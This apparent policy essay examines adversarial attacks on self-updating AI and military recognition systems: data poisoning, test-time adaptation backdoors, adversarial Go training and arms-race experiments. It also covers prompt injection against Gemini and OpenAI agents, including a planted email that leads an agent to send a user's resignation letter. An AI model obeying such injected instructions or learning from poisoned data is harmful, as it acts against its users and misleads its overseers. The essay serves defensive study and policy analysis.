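A limit on each update slows the attack. With α = 0.001, the enemy needs 5,000 inputs, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adjust to the first snow of winter. If engineers instead never let the centre move more than 2 from where it started, the enemy can't move it to 5, but the detector can't follow a genuine change larger than 2 either.

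The figure of 500 assumes that the enemy supplies every accepted input. If a share q comes from the enemy and the rest are genuine inputs at the original centre, the genuine ones pull the detector back. The two pulls balance when the centre has moved by

s = qr / (1 − q).

However long the attack lasts, the centre settles 0.11 from its original position with q = 10% and 0.67 with q = 40%. If the enemy supplies more than half of the inputs, the centre moves beyond 1, the detector starts rejecting genuine inputs as abnormal, and nothing pulls the centre back.

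Mixing trusted reference data into every update keeps the enemy's share of the training data low even when most of what the system sees comes from the enemy, as may happen every day to a drone over enemy territory. But the enemy must not be able to influence the reference data. The Polygraph paper proposed comparing suspicious traffic with ordinary traffic recorded before attackers knew about the flaw. Newsome and colleagues showed that a patient attacker could get round this by planting the misleading strings in ordinary traffic before finding any flaw to exploit. Likewise, an enemy that expects a war could drive oddly marked trucks along its border roads for years beforehand.

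### Models that adapt to every batch

Test-time adaptation gives the enemy the most direct way to manipulate a model, because the model changes while it processes the enemy's inputs. Many of these methods handle images in batches and adjust the model to the average and spread of its internal values across the batch. Each image therefore affects how the model processes the others, including images the attacker has never seen.

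Attacks published between 2023 and 2025 exploited self-training either to make the model less accurate overall or to make it misidentify a whole class of objects. The second kind is easy to notice, because if the model labels every truck as a tree, the operator will see far too many trees, even without knowing the correct labels.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, describe a more selective attack that makes the model misread only images containing a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch. They assumed a shared service that adapts to images from many users. The attacker could submit images and had a copy of the original model, but didn't know which adaptation method the service used and couldn't see other users' images. On three standard collections of degraded images, the model gave about 90% of the images with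 the trigger the label the attacker wanted. Its other answers stayed close to their usual pattern, and Nguyen and Nguyen report that the attack remained effective against existing defences.

The effect resembles a backdoor, but the attacker never touches the training data or the original model. An inspection before deployment, like those the TrojAI programme developed, would find nothing because the attack happens after deployment. Monitoring the pattern of answers constrains the attacker a little. Nguyen and Nguyen found that in 99.9% of the steps in computing the attack, the changes that made it more effective conflicted with those that kept it hidden. They prioritised effectiveness, and the attack still stayed inconspicuous.

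The attack works only when the attacker's images are processed in the same batch as the victim's. It also needs precise changes to image files, and RAND's desert test showed that a drone's camera easily loses such detail. A single drone that adapts to its own video is therefore harder to attack this way than a central service that analyses pictures from many sources, including social media, where the enemy can post any file.

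One defence uses statistics that a few extreme values can't move far. MedBN, for example, replaces the batch average with figures based on the median, the middle value. Suppose seven genuine images each give an internal value of 1 and three planted images each give 9. The average is 3.4, but the median is still 1. The protection ends when the enemy supplies more than half the batch, and an enemy who knows about the median can plant moderate values instead of extreme ones.

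Koziak and Guo (2026) propose another defence, SAFER, in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. SAFER makes several blurred or otherwise altered copies of each image and checks how well the model's internal responses to them agree. It drops the copy that agrees least with the rest and combines the model's answers on the others. The model then adapts to the combined answer, so a single corrupted copy has less influence on the update.

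SAFER made several adaptation methods more resilient on three image collections. But the attacks were generated on a substitute model before the test began, so the attacker could not adjust them to SAFER. *ATAC*, which also compares altered copies of an image, lost most of its accuracy once the attacker knew how it worked. SAFER may do better, but only a test in which the attacker adapts to it would show that. Koziak and Guo also assume that blurring weakens the attack, which is reasonable for faint perturbations but does not hold for stripes a foot wide.

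### Data as a military target

A modern intelligence platform can fairly be described as a shared service that takes in data from many sources. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that armed forces' growing reliance on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. The US military uses the Maven Smart System for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI systems to support decisions, and Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target US bases. An armed force that wants to corrupt an opponent's data therefore has many systems it could target, and opponents could target its own data in the same way.

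*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, considers poisoning as a tactic the United States might use, and warns that the country should expect others to use it in return. In its example, a surveillance classifier learns from contaminated terrain data and then misreads the battlefield. Ordinary sabotage usually has immediate, visible effects, as the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* notes, whereas poisoned data may do its damage much later. The errors can be subtle and hard to detect afterwards, according to IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*.

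According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoned models in its own systems, though civilian researchers have found hostile content in the training data of widely used models. Much of this discussion concerns data used to train a model before delivery, which its owner has months to check. When a system retrains in the field, there is far less time to check the data.

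### What an update gives away

The worm with 400 extra strings dropped the next one when the filter suddenly started blocking copies that had been getting through. At the National Academies workshop, Wenke Lee, one of Perdisci's co-authors, described a similar use of a detector's responses. An attacker sends test packets, notes which ones get through, and gradually works out what the detector accepts.

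An enemy can learn about a fielded system in the same way, and learns more from each response when the system responds faster and more precisely. If drones ignore striped trucks for a week and then start hitting them, the enemy knows that someone has noticed the stripes and how long it took. The enemy could also risk a few old trucks in different paint to find out which part of the pattern the update covers.

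Delaying the update would hide some of this but wouldn't have helped against the worm. The worm stays the same until a new signature appears, so a system that waits collects more copies of the same misleading sample while the worm keeps spreading. In the example of the truck with ten decorations, weekly updates would give the enemy 70 days instead of ten.

Delaying an update is more useful when the system gets better information in the meantime. A ground patrol may inspect a wreck, or a second sensor may show that a supposed truck was plywood. Delay also helps against attacks on test-time adaptation, which rely on the model changing before anyone can check the batch. A force could therefore respond quickly in ways that are easy to reverse, such as by alerting operators to striped vehicles, and update the model only after checking the examples.

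### Quarantine and rollback

Quarantine keeps suspicious inputs out of training until a person or a separate system has examined them. Veldanda and colleagues used quarantine in their backdoor defence, but they tested it against an attacker trying to use a backdoor, not one trying to fill the quarantine with misleading images.

Perdisci and colleagues examined what happens when an attacker plants fakes among the samples a system learns from. One proposal for collecting clean worm samples used two layers of decoy computers. The first layer was made up of real machines, and the system kept only the traffic that infected machines sent to the second. This should have excluded harmless fakes, which can't infect a machine. But the attacker's worm sends a fake with every copy of itself, so infected machines would send fakes to the second layer too. Filtering them out by content would have been difficult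 because the attacker could choose from a very large number of strings. Perdisci and colleagues concluded that the defender needs several sensors that analyze what the traffic does, and has to compare their results.

A military system would make the same mistake if it collected everything near a confirmed attack and labeled it all hostile. After a strike on a striped truck, the surrounding frames would also contain whatever the enemy had parked next to it, and the system would label that hostile too.

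Rollback means keeping old versions of the model and returning to one after a bad update. It suits a sudden failure, such as an update that makes a drone fire at ambulances. Gradual poisoning is harder to undo because there is no obvious last good version. In the toy case, the detector's centre has moved by 1 after 100 inputs and by 2 after 200, and each version looks almost the same as the one before it. To see how far the model had drifted, engineers would need a fixed set of trusted test images that they never use for training.

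An enemy can also exploit the rollback. Returning to last month's model removes the poison, but it also removes every countermeasure added since then. If the enemy provokes a rollback by deliberately poisoning an update in a way the defender will notice, striped trucks may fool the restored model again. To avoid that, the defender has to store the verified examples separately from the model, so that engineers can restore the old version and then retrain it on everything except the suspect data.

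## Does repeated attack make a system more robust?

Repeated attack does make a system better at resisting the attacks it has met, as long as it keeps training on all of them. The claim that a system "grows more robust with each attack" usually suggests more than that, and it can mean any of three things:

- The system resists attacks it has met.
- It resists attacks it has not met.
- New attacks still beat it, but they cost the enemy more to find.

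A classifier retrained on striped trucks may find every striped truck and still miss spotted ones as often as before. If the enemy needs only a new stencil to paint the spots, the retraining has made the system better at resisting the original attack, but it hasn't improved resistance to other attacks or made them harder to carry out.

Nassim Taleb coined the word "antifragile" in a 2012 book for things that gain from harm, as muscles do from exercise. A system is antifragile only if, because of one attack, the next, different attack does less damage or takes the enemy more effort or resources, and if that improvement is worth more than whatever the first attack destroyed. Patching the hole the enemy found is not enough, because it only makes the system as secure as its owner already thought it was.

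### A game with three disguises

A small game with invented numbers shows what learning from attacks can achieve in theory. The enemy can disguise its trucks with stripes, netting or mud. The defender has three versions of a classifier and can run one at a time on each drone. The table gives the share of trucks that each version finds.

| Classifier | Stripes | Netting | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe version | 90% | 10% | 50% |
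| Netting version | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Mud version | 10% | 50% | 90% |

As in rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to another. Suppose the defender always responds to the latest attack. When it installs the stripe version of the classifier, the enemy switches to netting. When it installs the netting version, the enemy switches to mud. When it installs the mud version, the enemy goes back to stripes, so after three updates the defender needs the stripe version again.

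The defender's results then depend only on how quickly each side responds, and they don't improve from one round to the next. The defender finds 10% of trucks from the time the enemy switches until it updates its own system, and 90% from then until the enemy switches again. If the defender takes three days to respond and the enemy takes one, the defender finds (3 × 10% + 1 × 90%) / 4 = 30% of trucks on average. With the speeds reversed, it would find 70%.

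In 1951 George Brown proposed a procedure called fictitious play, in which each side answers the average of everything the other has done so far. If half of the trucks on record had stripes, 30% had netting and 20% had mud, the stripe version would have found

0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%

of them. The netting version would have found 54% and the mud version 38%, so the defender runs the stripe version. As the record grows, each new attack changes the average less. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that when both sides of a game like this follow the procedure, the shares in which they use their options approach an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. In this game the equilibrium is to use each option a third of the time.

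A force could apply this by giving each drone one of the three versions at random. The force would then find 50% of trucks on average, whichever disguise the enemy chose and however well the enemy understood the system. The choice of version has to be random because an enemy who can predict which one the defender will run next can choose the disguise that beats it.

But further attacks don't raise the 50%, which is the most these three classifiers can guarantee. Only a better classifier would raise it. Through fictitious play, a defender therefore learns to make the best use of the countermeasures it has, but it doesn't become antifragile.

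Even that result requires a fixed, finite set of attacks, a memory of all of them, and accurate feedback. A fourth disguise that every version misses 90% of the time would cut the guarantee from 50% to 10%. A system that forgets earlier attacks, like the image classifier that Dai and colleagues fine-tuned only on the newest one, repeatedly becomes vulnerable to attacks it had learned to resist. Some developers of language-model defences address this problem. *CoER* (2026), for example, describes a method that trains attacker and defender against past opponents as well as current ones.

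Inaccurate feedback can come from the system's own mistakes as well as from misleading examples planted by an enemy. Suppose the enemy sends equal numbers of striped and netted trucks while the drones run the stripe version. The drones find 90% of the striped trucks and 10% of the netted ones, or 50% overall, while the netting version would find 70%. But the stripe version looks best by a wide margin when judged on the drones' record, because that record contains nine striped trucks for every netted one.

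### Nine rounds of Go

The most thorough experiment on repeated attack used the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In 2023 researchers trained an attacking program that lost to amateurs but beat KataGo in 97% of games. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captured the ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove this weakness. They chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. The attacker can make only legal moves, and resisting attacks doesn't require a program to play worse against ordinary opponents. Human novices can also learn to stop the ring attack after a short explanation.

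KataGo's developer had already started to patch it in December 2022, by beginning a small share of its training games from positions containing rings, and KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. They also found an unrelated "gift attack", which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit. The developer added both attacks to the training data, but another new ring attacker trained by the researchers won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. Variants of the original attack thus still worked on a program in public use after 17 months of patching.

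Their own training was more systematic and ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new version. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play normal Go well. They tested the final version against an attacker from the same line that had been trained further, and against a new one that had never played the intermediate versions.

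The results depend on how deeply KataGo searches, measured in visits (roughly the number of positions it examines before each move). With about 64 visits or more, it plays at a superhuman level.

| Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the defender had just trained against | 256 | Under 5% | Not stated |
| Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
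| Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |

The training worked against old attacks. Each version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on, and it could usually beat all the earlier ones too. The researchers attribute this to a training set large enough to hold games from every round. KataGo also had accurate feedback, since every game of Go has a clear winner. It therefore met two of the three requirements of fictitious play, but it did not face a small, fixed set of attacks. The number of possible Go strategies is finite but far too large for nine rounds to cover.

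The training mostly failed against new attacks. Every successful attacker in the nine rounds still used a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Humans find these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned a series of particular rings without learning the general idea that rings can be captured. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either. A newly trained program based on a vision transformer lost 78% of its games to an adapted ring attacker.

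The evidence is mixed on whether the hardened program took more computing to attack. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker learned to beat it sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unprotected program. But the fresh attacker did much worse against deeper search. It stopped improving when it was winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack soon worked against deep search too. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, concludes that the new attacks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

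The 26% figure makes the attacker's task look easier than it was, because the defender's total includes the computing used to teach KataGo to play Go in the first place. Within the nine rounds, the attack side used 18 times as much computing as the defence side, so repairing a known weakness took far less computing than finding a new one. That is progress for the defender, although a 42% loss rate at great search depth would still be disastrous for a weapon.

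The fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the system it attacked searched eight times as much, with no retraining. A drone might benefit similarly from taking more looks at a doubtful object before classifying it, though this would take time and use battery power. But the final attacker won 42% of games against a system that searched 128 times as much as the 512-visit system the fresh attacker faced, so more search does not protect against every attack.

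These attackers could query KataGo's network for its evaluation of any position. An enemy army would rarely have such access, but a truck's crew can vary far more than a Go player, who can only choose where to place stones.

### When both sides keep adjusting

Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that update while the attacker is still learning. An earlier study, *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023), had tried a similar approach, and its defence largely held. In that study, the attacker wants an image classifier to give a particular wrong label but can see only the labels the classifier returns. The attacker submits up to 5,000 altered images, using each returned label to choose the next alteration.

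The defence checks for sequences of images that look like such a search. When it finds one, it returns the classifier's second choice of label, which sends the search in the wrong direction. Both the attack and the defence used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to adjust their own settings. The table shows how often two types of self-adjusting attack succeeded on a standard collection of tiny images.

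| Defence | Attack by random search | Attack that estimates the classifier's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed settings | 93% | 85% |
| Self-adjusting, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Self-adjusting throughout, worst case | 5% | 23% |

The worst-case figures ranged from 1% to 36% across two image collections, with and without adversarial training of the classifier. The defence barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. As the attacker and defender adapted in turn, the attacker's success rate swung up and down and then levelled off, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues interpret as a sign of equilibrium.

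This is roughly the result that fictitious play predicts, probably because the experiment came close to meeting its conditions. Both sides adjusted settings that the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers distinguish between tuning known tools and inventing new ones, and they did not try to automate invention.

They did test the defence against a different adaptive attack from other researchers. In the harder case on the same images, the attack succeeded 50% of the time against a defence that had not trained on it and 5% of the time after retraining. The defence also depends on the attacker sending many related queries. It could protect a shared image-analysis service, but an enemy who tests new paint on a few old trucks gives it very little to detect.

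### Robots that rewrite their software

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had AI coding agents invent programs to disrupt a robot and another agent invent programs to protect it. After each of eight rounds, both sides saw the opposing code and the results, then revised their own code. This was self-repair by rewriting software, with no retraining of the underlying AI models.

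One test used a simulated self-driving car on a clear 60-metre road. In the second round, all five attacks stopped the car from finishing. The defending agent found that several tricks, such as false obstacles and false speed limits, had the same effect later in the software chain. It wrote a backup driver that took over at that point in the chain, and in the third round the car reached its goal in all five matches.

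This is a better kind of learning than memorising five attacks, because one repair dealt with what they had in common. But the repair lasted only one round, because the agent had written the backup driver to stand down if another program was already issuing driving commands. An attacker issued some, and the car crashed. The car reached its goal in 18 of the 40 matches.

A simulated humanoid robot did worse. When it had no defence, 30 of the 40 attacks disrupted its three-metre walk. With the defence running, it completed 11 of 90 walks under those attacks, or 12%. One repair lowered the largest tilt value the robot would accept from about 20 degrees to 13, and the robot then completed two of three walks under the attack that the repair addressed. Later attacks used errors small enough to stay within its limits.

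Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the agents recovered from particular attacks but did not achieve sustained robustness. The researchers ran each test only once, on very simple tasks, and the attackers had access to the robot's internal messages. A real enemy would first have to gain that access. Even so, the failure of the backup driver suggests that every countermeasure adds new software that the enemy can also attack.

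### Retraining language models

The largest body of evidence from systems in public use concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent will read. A military assistant that summarises captured documents would face the same problem.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 model on attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0. In a test of 1,799 prompts containing the old attacks, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there.

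They then reran three automated attack methods from the start against the new model. The attacks tried to make an assistant leak a passport number through email or a calendar. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
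| Actor Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training helped in every case, even with the unfamiliar tool, so some of the robustness carried over. But an attacker needs only the best of the three methods, and that method remained almost as effective on the calendar. All three methods had also supplied attacks for the training data, so this didn't test robustness to an entirely new method.

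The new attacks also didn't clearly require more queries. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0. Actor Critic needed nearly three times as many as before on email, but fewer on the calendar.

A simpler measure worked better in the worst case. When Shi and colleagues added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. On the older model, the warning alone had held it to 10.8%. But the warning could block sharing that the user wants, and the researchers suspect it would work less well against more complex attacks than it did in their simple test.

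OpenAI runs a continuous version of this cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an AI attacker that tests injections in a simulator, sees how the agent reasoned, and improves the injections. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation letter to the chief executive. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it and strengthens the safeguards around the agent.

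The defender here can find a weakness before the enemy does, and has access to the agent's reasoning that outsiders lack. An army could do the same with its own models. OpenAI gives no before-and-after figures for the update. It says the aim is to make attacks harder, and it considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacking model trained against a varied group of defending models, all of which improved together. In scenarios it had not trained on, the attacking model broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. One class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability.

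The 0.05% figure resembles KataGo's 95% win rate against the attacker it had just trained on. OpenAI had finished training GPT-Red before using it on GPT-5.6, so the figure measures resistance to a known opponent, though in unfamiliar scenarios. A corresponding test of new attacks would require training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6. The result also depends on the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against the same model.

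*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) provides better evidence for resistance to unfamiliar attacks. After a language model trained in a contest with an attacking model, three established jailbreaking methods that adapt to their target succeeded less often against it. Their success rates fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, from 48.8% to 10.0% and from 61.6% to 25.3%. The benefit was smaller for the third method, which was least like the training. It produces text that people can't easily read, and the training mainly aimed at other kinds of attack.

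A system seems to gain more from repeated attack when the attacker keeps adapting. In *CoDeL* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained against each other for ten rounds, and the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. With a fixed set of attacks, the rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, after which the defender had little left to learn. When only the attacker could learn, its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. A military system that trained on a library of old attacks would probably stop improving quickly too, and its excellent scores would not mean it was well prepared for the next attack.

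### The attacker learns too

Benchmark scores in 2026 can make it seem that repeated hardening has nearly solved the problem of adversarial attacks. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against the browser agent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

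In 2025, adaptive attacks defeated many published defences, often ones that had scored almost perfectly against fixed attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested adaptive attacks again in November 2026, using a team of AI agents as the attacker. The agents tried to get a model to make an irrelevant but harmless tool call. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each of four Gemini models resisted the strongest attacker.

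| Model under attack | Held out for 150 attempts | Held out for 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

The comparison of successive Gemini models is some of the best support for the claim that new attacks come to take more effort. Each later model withstood more attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon withstood most of the attacks altogether. The models also differ in general ability, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so the deployed products should do better.

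The attackers improved as well. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in practically every scenario when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, but in only 87% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of Argon itself. A defender can therefore become more robust against attackers of a given strength and still be breached more often if the enemy gets better AI.

Attackers also gain from practice. In the same study, Kurakin and colleagues had Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list of strategies. When the list stayed empty, the defender held out for 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios. When Argon could add each successful strategy to the list and use it in later scenarios, the defender held out in only 5%. The defender was not learning during this test, so the result doesn't show who would win if both sides learned. But in a war the enemy also learns from each successful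 attack, so the defender benefits overall only if it learns more from the attack than the enemy does.

The number of attempts matters nearly as much as the attacker's skill. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%, and an enemy in a long war can make more than 200 attempts.

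Retraining a detector also achieves less when the attacker can try again. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that searches for attacks on whatever defence is in place, points out that training a detector on the attacks it finds would only restart the search. The strongest defences it tested restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. An instruction hidden in an email could not, for example, supply the address to which the agent sends a file. The nearest military equivalent is a rule that a drone may not fire based on its camera's classification alone. That rule would still apply if the enemy used a disguise that was not in the classifier's training data.

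## Should a fielded military system be allowed to retrain itself?

A fielded military system probably shouldn't be allowed to retrain itself if the part that learns helps choose what a weapon fires at and nobody checks each update before it takes effect. The case for self-training is better for radar receivers and jammers, which may have only seconds to respond to a new signal. US policy doesn't ban self-training, but it calls for new tests after a weapon system changes, and people have no time to run them if the system changes in flight.

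According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019), commanders need a weapon to be trustworthy, meaning that it predictably does the right thing in ethically difficult conditions. They also need it to be responsive when conditions are unpredictable. These needs are in tension because every update that makes a weapon more responsive also changes the system that people had learned to trust.

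### The case for learning in the field

The argument for allowing a fielded system to retrain itself is that enemies change their methods faster than laboratories can respond, and may also cut the links needed to deliver updates. They can also study a model that never changes and beat it repeatedly. On this view, a system that has to keep working must be able to learn in the field.

The claim about speed is true of some threats, since even the US Air Force's three-hour goal for updates is too slow for a radar that becomes dangerous in seconds. But removing people from the process saves only the time they take. Suppose a unit needs three days to notice that its drones are failing to recognise striped trucks, and another day to collect pictures of them. Retraining then takes 4 hours, testing 8, an engineer's approval 12 and delivery 2, so the whole update takes 122 hours. A drone that retrained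 itself would skip approval and delivery, and finish in 108. If the enemy repaints its trucks every ten days, the recogniser would be up to date 55% of the time instead of 49%.

Those figures are invented, but detection can also take a long time in practice. A radar receiver, by contrast, may detect an unfamiliar signal within a second and need a few more seconds to try a response, so a ten-minute wait for human approval would account for nearly all of the delay.

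The war in Ukraine provides good evidence for the claim about broken links. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, call the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. They conclude that drones need to navigate, and find and identify targets, on their own. But a drone can do this with a fixed model. A one-way attack drone has little use for learning, because whatever it learns is lost when it explodes. A drone that comes home can get its update by cable. The argument for learning applies best to systems that stay out of contact for a long time, such as submarines or aircraft on long patrols.

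A broken link also makes learning harder, because it cuts the drone off from its operator's corrections and other drones' experience. If a recogniser needs 20 examples of a striped truck and each drone meets one confirmed example every ten days, 100 drones pooling their pictures would have enough in two days, while a drone on its own would need 200 days.

Bondar and Mande warn that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems and "learning from every engagement". But engineers can do that learning between flights, and CSIS gives no evidence that Russia's V2U drone retrains itself. Bondar and Mande propose that the United States experiment in its own exercises, with systematic evaluation after each mission. That would speed up learning without giving a weapon control of its own updates.

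Feldman and colleagues explain how an enemy could exploit a fixed model. The most capable models are few and often public, so an opponent can download one and search it for weaknesses. An armed force might adapt the same model by transfer learning, which means retraining it on a smaller, related dataset. That changes only a small part of the network, so many of the weaknesses would probably remain.

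To remedy this, they want armed forces to build different models for the same task and to modify or rebuild them regularly, so that capturing one doesn't give the enemy a dependable attack. There is often only one "best" model for a set of data, and if everybody uses it, an enemy who breaks it has broken every system that relies on it. One way to vary the models would be to evolve the structure of the networks, which could produce designs that an enemy can't predict.

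A laboratory can do all of this before deployment, so the weakness of fixed models supports diversity more than it supports learning in the field. Feldman and colleagues did not measure how much diversity helps, and RAND's shelved models gained little from it.

Faster updates with human approval would therefore meet much of the need, and they seem feasible. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which get complex products to market quickly by testing them iteratively. It made 13 recommendations and concluded that wider use of those practices could speed up weapons acquisition.

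The Pentagon wants to adapt faster. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, according to an internal memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Part of the command's mission is to "operationalize adaptation", which could mean anything from quicker purchasing to self-training.

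A system should not retrain itself unless the update is an improvement, even if enemies are fast, links are broken and fixed models are easy to study. A system can forget old attacks while it learns a new one, or learn what the enemy wants it to learn, and without a link nobody at base would know.

### The case against

Test results apply only to the version tested. To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, testers must see it classify about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A computer can run 3,000 stored images through each new version in minutes. Realistic trials against people trying to fool the system take far longer, and nobody can repeat them during a mission.

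Haigh proposes testing the learning process instead of the finished model. That is reasonable for a system that learns from natural data, but here the enemy supplies some of the data. If an enemy chooses between two kinds of decoy on each of 20 occasions, the system could have any of about a million (2²⁰) training histories. Testers would need to find the worst of these histories or prove that even the worst is acceptable.

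A commander also has to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. Alhajjar warned that it is hard to predict exactly how an AI system will respond to an attack, even an expected one. Supporters of self-training can fairly reply that this is also true of fixed models, since the Ukrainian classifiers' behaviour around striped trucks was uncertain without any retraining.

The reply is good, but it leaves out what operators learn about a system by using it. A crew that has worked with a fixed recogniser for a month may know that it misses vehicles under netting, and check the netting themselves. If the recogniser changes overnight, that knowledge is out of date, and two drones in the same unit may have different faults. Soldiers also learn in the field, and commanders trust them, but a commander can ask a soldier what he concluded from yesterday's fighting and correct him.

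The most serious objection is that retraining can make fatal mistakes more likely even when it works as intended. One of Alhajjar's examples of such a mistake is an autonomous weapon that misidentifies friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones. Suppose 20 striped military trucks and 2,000 civilian vehicles use a road. The old recogniser finds 20% of the trucks and mislabels 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, so it finds four trucks and makes two false identifications. After retraining, it finds 80% of the trucks but mislabels 5 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, so it finds 16 trucks and makes ten false identifications. An analyst watching surveillance video would gladly accept eight more false alarms for twelve more trucks, but an attack drone that fired at everything it identified would hit ten civilian vehicles instead of two.

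An outdated recogniser can also get people killed, since the trucks it misses may carry shells to the front. An update might reduce both misses and false identifications, but someone has to test it to find out whether it has, and self-training would skip that test.

People already disagree about how far to trust AI in weapons, even when it doesn't retrain itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons because frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough". Amodei was talking about large general-purpose models, and a small image recogniser may be more dependable at its one task. Still, if a model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, it is hard to see why it should be trusted to retrain itself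 and then choose them.

The last difficulty is assigning responsibility. Suppose a drone updates itself eleven times during a flight and then destroys a farmer's lorry. The engineers, the testers and the commander each have a fair excuse. The engineers can show that the version they delivered would not have fired, the testers approved that version and never saw the one that did, and the commander launched a weapon that had passed its tests.

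An armed force could adopt a rule that holds whoever turns on a system's self-training accountable for the results. Investigators would at least know who was responsible, but the rule would be fair only if that person had enough information to judge the risk.

Feldman and colleagues want every system to keep a record that links its inputs to its actions, because they expect weapons to act so quickly that people can analyse most of their decisions only afterwards. For a system that retrains itself, investigators would also need each version of the model and the data used for each update.

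Storing the versions takes little space if the system changes only a small part of itself. The hypothetical final layer in Haigh's design had 5,140 numbers, which take up about 20 kilobytes, so 180 versions would need less than 4 megabytes. A network that retrained all of its 25 million numbers would need about 18 gigabytes for the same number of versions. In either case, the record would be lost if the drone were destroyed and no copy were stored elsewhere.

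### What the rules require

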